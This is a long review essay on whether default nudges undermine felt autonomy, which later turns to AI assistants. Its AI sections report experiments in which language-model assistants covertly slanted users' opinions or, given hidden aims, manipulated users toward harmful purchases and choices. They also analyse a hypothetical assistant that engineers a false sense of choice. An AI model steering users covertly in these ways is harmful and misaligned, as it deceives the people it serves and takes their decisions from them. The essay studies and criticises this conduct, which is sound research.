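Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder of Utrecht University began with a hypothetical choice in *And How Would That Make You Feel?* (2020). They asked people to imagine moving into a flat where they could rent green amenities for a few dollars a month each. One group saw all 14 amenities already ticked, another saw an appeal to think of the environment and select as many as possible, and a third saw a plain list. People didn't select any amenities themselves, so the researchers explained the technique and asked how they would have felt about their choice.

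Four statements adapted from a questionnaire about exercise, including "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself", measured expected autonomy. People rated each from 1 to 5. A second study replaced the amenities with a single choice of electricity supply. In the third, the explanation given to some people left out the remark that most people do not notice nudges.

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, used the same scale with a new scenario. People imagined filling in a five-minute online questionnaire and being asked to do a longer version, which would take another five minutes for no extra pay. In the default group, "Longer Version" was already ticked. The table gives the average expected autonomy in both sets of studies.

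| Study | No nudge | Default, fully explained | Default, with less or no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Study 1 (455 people) | 3.89 | 3.36 | not tested |
| 2020, Study 2 (601 people) | 3.72 | 3.31 | not tested |
| 2020, Study 3 (750 people) | 3.65 | 3.22 | 3.48 |
| 2021, Study 1 (451 people) | 3.96 | 3.80 | not tested |
| 2021, Study 3 (660 people who imagined the choice) | 3.90 | 3.69 | 3.78 |

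In all five studies, people expected an explained default to make them feel less autonomous, although the difference in the 2021 Study 1 was not significant (p = .081). The expected drop in autonomy was smaller in the 2021 scenario, perhaps because five minutes matters less than a monthly bill. Even with a default, average autonomy ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

In both studies that varied the explanation, only the group given the fully explained default scored significantly lower than the no-nudge group. Wachner and colleagues conclude from the 2020 result that people are mainly put off by hearing that nudges go unnoticed. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since the two default groups did not differ significantly from each other in that study (p = .094) or in the 2021 study (p = .395).

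The open appeal to think of the environment had no effect on expected autonomy, which averaged 3.89 with or without it. But people did report more pressure with the appeal, rating it 38 out of 100, compared with 23 for the plain list and 50 for the default. Students in Moller and colleagues' study had felt less self-determined after an experimenter pressed them face to face, but a printed sentence is much easier to ignore. People apparently mind being asked to choose the green option less than having it chosen for them in advance.

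### What people report after a default

In Study 2 of the 2021 paper, 454 people actually chose whether to take the longer questionnaire, instead of imagining the choice. With no default, 45% chose the longer version, compared with 61% when it was already ticked. Telling a third group that most people chose the longer version made little difference, with 48% choosing it. Felt autonomy averaged 3.83 across the study and did not differ significantly between the groups.

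Study 3 combined the two approaches, with 1,322 people in six groups. Three groups imagined the choice and three made it. Of the three that made it, one had no default, one had an unexplained default, and one had a default with an explanation beside it. Again, neither the default nor the explanation significantly affected how autonomous people felt when they made the choice. Those who only imagined an explained default expected to feel about 0.2 points less autonomous.

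Wachner and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how much a nudge will bother them, just as they overestimate the emotional effect of many events. But imagining a choice without being able to make it may feel restrictive, or may lead people to judge nudging on principle. The researchers mention such possibilities and so compare each nudged group only with its own control group. They therefore infer the gap between expectation and experience from a significant result in one half of the study and a nonsignificant result in the other.

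The default in Study 3 also didn't clearly work. Without a default, 43.4% of people chose the longer version, compared with 49.5% with a default and 49.3% with an explained one, and neither increase was significant. Among people who correctly remembered how the question had looked, the unexplained default raised the share from 45% to 61.6%, still with no sign of lower autonomy. The explained default did not work even in this group. The study therefore shows that people can see a ticked box, be swayed by it and feel free, but it doesn't show this for people who had read how the box might influence them.

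Study 2 also used a deception that affects what the ratings mean. After people had rated their autonomy, the researchers told them that their answer had made no difference to the length of the questionnaire, so nobody in any group had outcome control. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups, but it shows that people can score well above the midpoint of this scale after a choice that changed nothing.

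### Appliances and a small bonus

In 2021, Patrik Michaelsen and two colleagues published three experiments with 2,083 people. One group had the green or charitable option preselected, a second had to make an active choice with nothing preselected, and a third had the opposite default and had to opt in to the green or charitable option. In Experiments 1 and 2, people imagined furnishing a flat and chose green or standard versions of ten appliances. In Experiment 3, they decided whether to keep a real bonus of 20 cents or give it to hurricane relief. They rated their autonomy from 1 to 9 on six statements about control and deliberateness.

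| Experiment and measure | Green or charitable default | Active choice | Opposite default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, green appliances chosen | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| Experiment 1, autonomy | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Experiment 2, green appliances chosen | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| Experiment 2, autonomy | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Experiment 3, gave the bonus | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Experiment 3, autonomy | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

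The defaults substantially changed people's choices but barely affected felt autonomy. Michaelsen and his colleagues then pooled the experiments to test whether the green or charitable default was meaningfully worse than active choice. Felt autonomy was 0.035 standard deviations higher with the default, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.14. This is better evidence than a nonsignificant result in a single study, because it rules out an average loss of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

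In the pooled results, people rated the default as a slightly greater threat to their freedom than active choice, by 0.13 standard deviations. The difference came mainly from the experiment with real money, where the ratings were 2.95 out of 9 for the default and 2.55 for active choice. When the same people were asked whether they objected to how the choice was set up, those with the default objected hardly more than the others.

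### Insurance plans and organ donation

Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019), in *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, found that a default can reduce one part of felt autonomy. They asked 139 psychology students in Crete to choose a health insurance plan in what they presented as a European Union survey. Students saw either three plans or nine, and for half of them the EU had supposedly preselected one. When the plan was preselected, 58% of students chose it, compared with 39% when it was not.

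Arvanitis and his colleagues measured perceived choice, volition and internal locus of causality separately, as Reeve, Nix and Hamm had done. The default lowered the average rating for internal locus of causality from 6.16 to 5.06 out of 7 when there were three plans, but had no effect when there were nine. The researchers had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people can manage three options by themselves but welcome some help with nine. The default did not significantly affect perceived choice or volition in either case.

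The drop with three plans is large, at nearly one standard deviation, but each group had only about 35 students, and the researchers found an effect on one of the six outcomes they tested. The larger studies used other scales, so they don't directly contradict this result. One of the statements about locus of causality was "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts". A student who leaves the EU's tick in place has good reason to rate that statement lower, and students who kept the default did rate their locus of causality lower than those who rejected it (4.83 against 5.88). This scale seems to come closer than the others to measuring who made the choice.

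Hypothetical insurance and five minutes of unpaid time are small stakes, and most of this research took place online. In *The effect of a default nudge on experienced and expected autonomy*, Weijers, Wachner and de Koning (2024) tested a default for donating food in the field. In *Does default organ donation registration compromise autonomous choice?*, Wachner, Adriaanse and colleagues (2022) studied a decision with much higher stakes, whether to register as an organ donor.

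From 2020, the Dutch government wrote to adults who had not recorded a decision about organ donation. Recipients could agree, refuse, or leave the decision to relatives or to someone they named. Anyone who had not answered six weeks after a second letter was registered as having "no objection". The letters went out province by province, so in spring 2021 researchers could survey people at different stages of the process. They used a nine-item autonomy scale, rated from 1 to 5.

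| Situation in spring 2021 | Average autonomy |
|---|---|
| Registered a decision before the new law | 4.20 |
| Received a letter and registered a decision | 3.95 |
| Had not yet received a letter | 3.62 |
| Received a letter, did not respond and became a donor by default | 3.28 |

All the differences were significant. Of the 163 people who had received letters and either registered or let the deadline pass, 111 had registered a decision and 52 had become donors by default. Combined into a single "nudged" group, they would have averaged about 3.74, slightly above people still waiting for a letter, and this average would have hidden the lower autonomy of the default donors.

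The study can't show that the default caused their lower ratings. The 52 were in this group because they hadn't replied, and people who put off a decision about their own death may feel less in charge of such things anyway. About 80% of the sample said they had registered before the law changed, compared with roughly half of Dutch adults, so the survey probably missed many people who avoid the subject. The 52 may also have been accurate in giving low ratings to statements such as "I deliberated this decision", because they may not have deliberated.

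### Can a nudge make people feel freer?

None of these experiments found that a default made people feel more autonomous than an active choice did. In Michaelsen's Experiment 2, people with the green default felt more autonomous than people with the opposite default (p = .029), but this was a comparison between two defaults. People may have liked finding the environmentally friendly choice already made. The difference did not recur in the donation experiment.

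There is a little evidence about other nudges. In the third of the 2020 expectation studies, people who imagined reading that most tenants chose green electricity expected more autonomy than people with no nudge (3.94 vs. 3.65), but only when the explanation didn't mention that nudges go unnoticed. The same kind of message slightly lowered expected autonomy in the 2021 scenario, though not significantly, and had no effect on people who actually received it. Such messages probably don't dependably make people feel freer.

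*Unpacking transparency in nudging*, a 2026 experiment with 1,916 people, tested a restaurant menu that listed sustainable dishes in a separate frame headed "Chef's choice". Some people saw only this menu, others saw it with a statement that its purpose was to steer people towards sustainable dishes, and a control group saw a plain menu. The nudge without disclosure did not improve any measure of autonomy. With disclosure, people agreed more than the control group, by 0.13 points out of 5, that the menu helped them choose and let them follow their preferences. Finding a menu helpful isn't quite the same as feeling free, and the disclosure did not significantly affect the items taken from self-determination research.

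The Dutch letters may have had a larger benefit. People who responded to one felt more autonomous than people still waiting, possibly because it prompted them to make a decision they had been postponing. If so, they benefited from being asked to choose, not from the default that would apply if they didn't. But the people who responded may have been more decisive to begin with.

### From feeling free to an ethical default

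Michaelsen and Sunstein (2023) later drew a moral conclusion from this kind of evidence, writing in *Default Nudges* that "taken as such, default nudges are both ethical and effective". Critics had argued that nudges fail to respect autonomy. People mostly feel fine after a nudge, and how they feel is the right evidence if they are the best judges of whether they kept their autonomy.

The obvious objection is that people would give the same scores if they had not noticed the influence. People who took a forced card from a magician also felt free. Michaelsen and his colleagues considered this objection in 2021 under the name "autonomy bias", a tendency of people to see themselves as the origin of their actions unless something strongly suggests otherwise. One of their replies is that if people judge themselves to be fine, they are fine, but by that standard no successful deception could count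 against autonomy. Their other reply is more useful because it can be tested. Some people in their experiments had read and understood a disclosure of the nudge and still felt autonomous.

If people feel free only because they don't know about the influence, telling them should make them feel less free. In Michaelsen's Experiment 2, a notice that preselection makes an option more likely to be chosen had no effect on felt autonomy. In Experiment 3, disclosure lowered it from 7.99 to 7.84 out of 9, but mainly among people making an active choice, who had no default. An explanation made no significant difference in the 2021 questionnaire study or in *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*, an online study of 905 participants by Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder. *Unpacking transparency in nudging* tested whether disclosed and undisclosed nudges were equivalent. For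 three of its four disclosure messages, it ruled out a difference in overall autonomy of more than about 0.11 points on a five-point scale.

Defaults also seem to work when people are told about them. *Transparency and nudging*, a 2024 overview, identifies only one study of this kind in which disclosure weakened the nudge, reducing the share of people who donated part of a bonus from 62% to 50%. In some other studies, disclosure increased compliance. These results count against the simplest version of the objection, that people would feel manipulated as soon as they heard about the nudge.

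These findings are less decisive against a more careful version of the claim. In Michaelsen's experiments, 38% and 47% of those who received the disclosure failed a question about it. Among those who passed in Experiment 3, 42.6% gave away the bonus under the charitable default and 41.9% under active choice, so the default barely affected their choices and gave them little to object to. The questionnaire study had a similar problem, since the explained default did not significantly change what people chose.

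The timing of the disclosure matters too. In these two sets of experiments and on the menu, people learned about the influence before or while they chose. Someone who reads that a ticked box sways people, and then leaves it ticked, could take the influence into account. That is a good reason to announce defaults, but these results don't show how people would have felt about a default they learned of only afterwards, which a test of reflective endorsement would show.

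People can also easily take a general warning to be about others. The disclosures explained that defaults affect choices, but did not tell anyone that the default had changed their own choice. Everyone analysed in Michaelsen's first two experiments could correctly report how the form was laid out, so they had seen the ticks. That does not mean they knew whether they would have answered differently without them.

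### Losses that the averages could hide

The studies were large enough to detect a loss of the size people had expected. In Study 3 of the questionnaire research, about 220 people made each version of the choice. A simple comparison of two groups that size has about a 90% chance of detecting a drop of 0.21 points, the loss people expected from an explained default, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 points.

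But a loss of autonomy can be hard to detect in an average if the default affects only some people. In Study 2, the share choosing the longer questionnaire rose by 16 percentage points, so the default presumably changed the answer of about one person in six. If each of them lost a full point on the five-point autonomy scale and nobody else lost anything, the group's average would fall by 0.16 points, and the study would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting that. In Study 3, where the default changed about 6% of people's choices, the same loss would lower the average by 0.06 points and would almost certainly go unnoticed. Michaelsen's pooled estimate is more precise, but it also averages people whose choice the default changed with people who would have chosen the same thing anyway.

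These calculations don't show that anyone suffered such a loss. Researchers can't easily identify the people a default moved, because nobody knows what each person would have done without it. The Dutch survey came closer by separating people according to how they responded. Autonomy was lower among those who had taken no action, though this design leaves the cause uncertain.

The choice of scale may also hide losses in felt autonomy. People given the menu with the undisclosed nudge scored 0.19 points worse than the control group on statements about manipulation, pressure and irritation. On items adapted from the exercise questionnaire, which Wachner and colleagues also drew on, the difference was 0.004 points. Those items measure whether people feel that a choice fits their goals and tastes and expresses who they are. Diners can agree that the curry suits them and also that the menu pushed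 them towards it. A study that used only the items from the exercise questionnaire would have reported no harm to autonomy.

Another defence from Michaelsen and his colleagues is that people may keep a default because they approve of its cause. That is plausible for hurricane relief and efficient dishwashers, but it would be more convincing if defaults worked mainly on people who already had a reason to go along with them. In three studies of food, green amenities and the longer questionnaire, Van Gestel and colleagues found that defaults and autonomous motivation each increased the favoured choice, but did not interact significantly. There was therefore no clear sign that the default had less effect on people who cared less about the goal. Interactions are hard to detect, so a modest one may exist, but these results give little support to the idea that a default merely helps people do what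 they already wanted.

The evidence supports the limited conclusion that most people who meet a low-stakes default with an easy opt-out feel about as free as people who choose without a default, and that a notice about the default seldom changes this. This matters to policymakers because a default that made people feel coerced would be harder to defend. But to conclude that the default is ethical, one must also assume that it can't wrong a person who feels free. People can reliably report whether they felt pushed, but they can't observe what they would have chosen without the default, so researchers needed a control group to find out that it had changed people's choices.

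## AI systems that leave users feeling in charge

Software that sorts posts or gives advice can influence people in ways that are harder to check than a default on a form, which is the same for everyone and plainly visible. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied an extreme case. People browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were, but for some of them it only shuffled the posts. They were more satisfied with a feed that had controls than with one that had none, whether or not the controls worked. When the posts didn't match what they expected, they often held themselves responsible.

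A later experiment by a team that included Vaccaro found a much smaller benefit. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a sham one, and others had no setting or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, which copied the original conditions more closely, found a similarly small effect.

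Most people ignored the settings, and only 28% of those with the sham slider moved it. Having a slider without using it made no clear difference. Hsu and colleagues asked about feelings of control separately from satisfaction, and estimated that using the sham slider raised the chance of a high control rating from 8% to 12%. The working slider did no better. However, people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may already have been more inclined to feel in control.

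The sham slider did change which posts appeared, so its users had the same blind outcome control as the game-show contestant. They were wrong about what they were controlling, and a minute of browsing gave them little chance to find out. Many real settings, such as "see fewer posts like this", are just as hard to check.

Liking a design is also different from feeling in control of it. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tested changes to the TikTok feed meant to strengthen users' sense of agency. Dividing the feed into pages had subtler measured effects, but people liked it best.

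### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether software that suggests words can change opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. Two other groups received suggestions for continuing their text from an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

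People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The assistant that was critical of social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Nobody had to accept a suggestion, and on average people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without one.

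Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only 34% of those who agreed, and about 20% of those who disagreed, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

Many of those who denied any influence may have been right, since the assistant may have changed the opinions of only a minority. But people are also poor judges of whether their opinions have changed. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, the assistant had shifted even those answers by 0.14 standard deviations. Someone who compares her present opinion with a memory that has also shifted will underestimate how much she has changed.

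The researchers gave the assistant a strong slant to find out what was possible, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant affects its users. They asked people whether they found the assistant useful, knowledgeable and balanced, but not how free they felt while writing.

### What an assistant can do that a default cannot

Unlike a default, which stays the same whatever the user does, the writing assistant responded to each sentence. Newer assistants can also choose or invent options for a particular user based on what they know about her, change their approach when she objects, and carry out what she agrees to. Some can already shop for a user.

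These abilities give whoever designs the assistant more control over the options. An employee who wonders about a preselected pension plan can look at a colleague's form and see the same box ticked. If an assistant recommends a plan to her in conversation, she may have no standard version to compare it with. She still has outcome control because she can refuse, but she may never learn which plans the assistant left out. If the assistant also completes the purchase, she has one less chance to see the alternatives herself.

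### Advice from an assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied whether an AI assistant could steer people's decisions in conversation. They gave each of 233 people three imaginary problems. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker with a low price but a costly subscription. People rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

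All the assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and received the user's scores on a short personality test. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden aim of moving the user towards one harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The researchers counted how often users' top choice changed for the worse or for the better. They also coded users' written comments for whether the assistant seemed helpful and for any mention of signs of a hidden motive.

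| Problem and measure | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, changed for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, changed for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases, found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases, mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems, changed for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
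| Emotional problems, changed for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems, found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems, mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, including 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant. Even by those figures, the manipulative assistants led to harmful changes at least 23 percentage points more often than the neutral one.

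Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, though for purchases, somewhat fewer people did than with the neutral assistant. The assistant with the list of tactics didn't lead to more harmful changes, but more of the shoppers who used it mentioned a hidden motive. Heavier influence was also easier to notice in the card tricks. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't write down.

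The stakes were low because people were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary shopper with someone else's budget. They might question an assistant more closely when spending their own money. It is also unclear how much tailoring mattered, since Sabour and colleagues did not test a manipulative assistant without the personality scores.

Finding an assistant helpful is different from trusting it or feeling autonomous. The researchers did not measure felt autonomy. They measured trust in AI before the conversations, and it did not significantly predict who would move towards a harmful purchase (p = .09).

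### Life choices suggested by a future self

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, came closer to measuring both influence and the feeling of being in charge. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Most then spent at least seven minutes talking to one or more simulations of themselves 30 years older, each of which had supposedly taken a particular path. The simulations had the person's face, artificially aged, and a copy of their voice. A control group thought about the decision as they usually would.

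One group met three future selves, including one who had taken a path the system invented from the person's stated goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, that path might be a professorship in bioengineering. In the end, eight of the 40 people in this group (20.0%) preferred the invented option, while one of the 37 in the control group (2.7%) preferred something other than their original two options. The reported p-value of .019 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives about .03.

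The sevenfold difference is less surprising than it seems, because nobody offered the control group a third option and they would have had to think of one themselves. A friend or careers adviser who proposed something new might have had the same effect. The researchers also designed the future selves to describe lives that had turned out well, which made every path they presented look attractive.

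Meeting both original future selves also led more people to change their preference (34.2%, compared with 10.8% in the control group). A single future self seemed to draw people towards its own path, but neither difference was significant (p = .068 and .054), and recalculating from the percentages and group sizes gives even weaker evidence.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured people's sense of agency before and after the conversations. It rose from 5.53 to 5.74 among people who had met only the future self from their second option, but the changes did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system could therefore influence what people preferred without a detectable loss of felt agency, although with about 38 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

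The Sense of Agency Scale comes from outside self-determination research. The researchers describe agency as the belief that one can start and sustain action towards a goal, which is closer to perceived control than to felt autonomy. For example, a young man might feel fully able to become a professor and still wonder whether the idea was his. Neither this experiment nor those by Jakesch and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues used an autonomy scale from self-determination research. Low-stakes defaults seem to steer people without reducing their felt autonomy, but none of these experiments shows whether an assistant can do the same.

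### How users rate real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand decisions to assistants in daily life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with Claude's, or lead her to act against her own values.

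Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude for the exact words of a romantic message and when to send it, then came back for the next instruction. Others asked whether their partner was abusive and accepted Claude's answer.

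These figures measure a risk of disempowerment, which may never lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues note that a doctor has similar power over a patient, and they don't count deference as disempowering in itself. In self-determination theory, following advice isn't disempowering in itself either. A woman who knows what she wants to tell her brother and asks Claude to put it politely may endorse every word.

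The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those showing that they had actually adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted or made judgments against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

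Those regrets are rare evidence of failed reflective endorsement outside the laboratory. The evidence is imperfect because many of the messages had led to rejection or a quarrel, and a user whose message went well might never have questioned who wrote it. People who still held their false beliefs had no reason to complain, so their high ratings show only that they liked the conversation.

A thumbs-up measures satisfaction, and the researchers had no ratings of felt autonomy. These users also chose whether to leave a rating. They may have come looking for reassurance and rated Claude highly for giving it. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that challenged them.

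Developers have often trained assistants on people's preferences, so it matters what people reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are expected to prefer them, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and selected the highest-scoring one. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The model did not strongly favour such replies, though the user ratings might have suggested it would, but it did little to prevent them.

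### Designing for autonomy and testing for it

In a 2020 book chapter, *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, Rafael Calvo, Dorian Peters, Karina Vold and Ryan argued that a product can support autonomy at one level and undermine it at another. They gave the example of a YouTube viewer who willingly picks each recommended video but finds that watching takes up time she wanted for something else. They therefore proposed that designers consider autonomy separately in the interface, in the task and in the user's life as a whole. A rating of how free someone felt while clicking would not cover all three.

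*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper on AI in education, applies self-determination theory to students who can have an AI assistant do their homework. It warns that students can feel empowered by such tools while becoming dependent on them. In one remedy it proposes, the teacher sets the learning objectives and the student negotiates the assignment with an assistant. One student might learn to code by designing a puzzle game and another by simulating a sport. If implemented, this would give students much more control over the options than picking an icon does.

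The paper also cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who practised with AI help and then lost access to it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had help. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for direct solutions, and those who asked for hints showed no such decline. The people who asked for solutions may have been less persistent to begin with. Still, checking whether people keep working without help is a useful test of how empowered they say they feel.

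Researchers can also, without asking users anything, examine how an assistant behaves. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they considered supportive of human agency. One language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another graded the replies against a list of faults.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user did | Average score |
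|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Put an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Included one false statement in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asked the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asked for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposed a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
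| Ask clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | 24.2% |

Models that scored well on one behaviour sometimes scored poorly on another. Anthropic's models had the best overall results and were the best at leaving important decisions to the user, at 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

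To check the automatic grading, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. The automatic grades agreed moderately with the average human score (.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual people agreed less with the average of the others (.32), so people differ considerably about what supports agency.

The benchmark improves on a thumbs-up rating because it should penalize a charming reply that ignores the user's values. However, each test covers a single reply to an imaginary user, so it can't detect steering that builds up over a conversation or show whether anyone would have chosen differently. Some of the standards are also debatable. When the imaginary user asked for a decision, the typical model hesitated but still recommended something, and it lost points for the recommendation. A real user who wanted a frank opinion might feel more autonomous after a well-reasoned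 recommendation than after a polite refusal. The study did not test this, because no real users rated how free the replies made them feel.

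## An assistant that engineers a sense of choice, judged by Kantian respect

Suppose an AI assistant helps people choose a health plan. It has read one user's medical records and bills and decided that plan B is best for her. When it shows users like her a neutral list of every plan they could join, 40% pick plan B. When it shows plan B beside two weak alternatives and says "it's your call", 85% do. Both groups rate their autonomy at 4.2 out of 5. These figures, and all those about health plans below, are imaginary. Low-stakes defaults have produced a similar pattern, but no experiment has yet shown that an assistant can produce it.

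If the arrangement never deters anyone from choosing plan B, it changes the choice of 45 users in every 100, slightly more than half of the 85 who pick the plan. The other 40 would have picked it from the neutral list. Users can't tell which group they are in, because each sees only one list and the ratings don't help them tell.

The assistant could act on its preference for plan B in several ways.

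| Version | What the assistant does | Can the user's answer change her plan? | Who decides which plans she considers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment without asking | Signs her up for plan B and tells her afterwards | No | She considers none |
| Engineered choice | Shows plan B beside two weak plans and says it's her call | Yes, to one of the weak plans | The assistant, without telling her |
| Ignored choice | Lets her pick from the full list, then signs her up for plan B regardless | No | She does, to no effect |
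| Open recommendation | Says that it favours plan B and why, and shows her the full list | Yes, to any plan | She does, with advice |
| Requested steering | Narrows the list and promotes one plan because she asked it to in advance | Yes, and she can ask for the full list | The assistant, at her request |

Philosophers dispute whether software can respect or wrong anyone. Readers who doubt that it can may attribute the assistant's decisions to the company that built it to behave this way.

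### What the Formula of Humanity forbids

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always as an end and never as a means only". In *The Right to Lie* (1986), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains that "humanity" here means the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning. The formula forbids using people as one would use a tool, with no regard for their right to decide whether to take part, but it allows other ways of using them. As Korsgaard points out in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, a shopper uses the clerk at the checkout, and a traveller uses the friend who drives her to the airport.

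Kant applies the formula to a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this treatment. Korsgaard takes "cannot" literally. The lender might be glad to give the money away, but he can't agree to what the borrower is doing because he doesn't know what it is. If he knows the promise is false and hands over the money anyway, he is making a gift or playing along rather than accepting a false promise.

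Korsgaard draws a test of possible consent from this. A person can agree to the way someone treats her only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. Anyone who uses a method that depends on her ignorance or powerlessness treats her as a mere means.

Onora O'Neill's *Between Consenting Adults* (1985) reaches a similar test after rejecting three easier ones, each of which the engineered choice might pass. The first is whether someone has the right personal manner, which O'Neill rejects because a brisk salesperson need not be using anyone, while a charming seducer may be. The second is whether people actually consent. O'Neill replies that people can agree to a proposal without agreeing to the aspect of it that matters morally. The user who clicks on plan B has agreed to the plan, but hardly to how the assistant picked the alternatives. The third is whether a fully rational person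 would agree, which O'Neill fears could justify coercing people in the name of their more rational selves.

O'Neill also thinks that, besides avoiding deception and coercion, treating others as persons may require taking account of their particular capacities and helping them pursue their own ends. An assistant that left a confused user alone with sixty plans wouldn't deceive her, but it might not meet this further requirement. Kantian respect therefore doesn't require the assistant to withhold its opinion.

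Thomas Hill (1991), in *Autonomy and benevolent lies*, asks why lies still seem at least somewhat objectionable when they break no promise, violate no professional duty and aren't expected to do any harm. *A Time to Lie* (2011) summarises his answer: respecting people's autonomy involves giving them a realistic picture of their situation, however bleak, and letting them decide. The assistant also means well, earns no commission on plan B and may be right about it.

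### Applying the tests

Enrolling a user without asking fails because she neither knows about the decision nor can change it when the assistant acts. Telling her afterwards gives her a realistic picture, as Hill requires, but the assistant has already made the decision. If she can easily cancel, the enrolment is more like a default, and how far it is compatible with respect for her depends on whether she learns of it in time.

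The ignored choice also leaves the user powerless, and it deceives her. She thinks her answer decides the plan, just as Kant's lender thinks he will get his money back. Korsgaard compares a similar case to stealing someone's voter registration card and then voting for the candidate she would have chosen anyway. The result is the same, but the thief has still wronged the voter by taking the decision away from her. By this argument, the assistant wrongs every user, including the 40 in every 100 who ask for plan B, get it, and never notice anything wrong.

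The engineered choice is harder to judge. The assistant offers the user three plans, two of which it picked because they are bad. She will get whichever one she chooses, so the decision among the three is hers, and the assistant may not have said anything false. But she probably assumes that the plans are a fair sample of what is available, or that they are the assistant's three best suggestions.

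An assistant may still be manipulating its user when it leaves her free to choose. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a father who wants his teenage son to stay off drugs and falsely tells him that his grandmother will pay him $50 for every drug test he passes. The son can take the tests or refuse, just as he could if the offer were real, but Stokke thinks many people would say that his father is manipulating him. The assistant similarly misleads its user about how plan B compares with the rest of the market.

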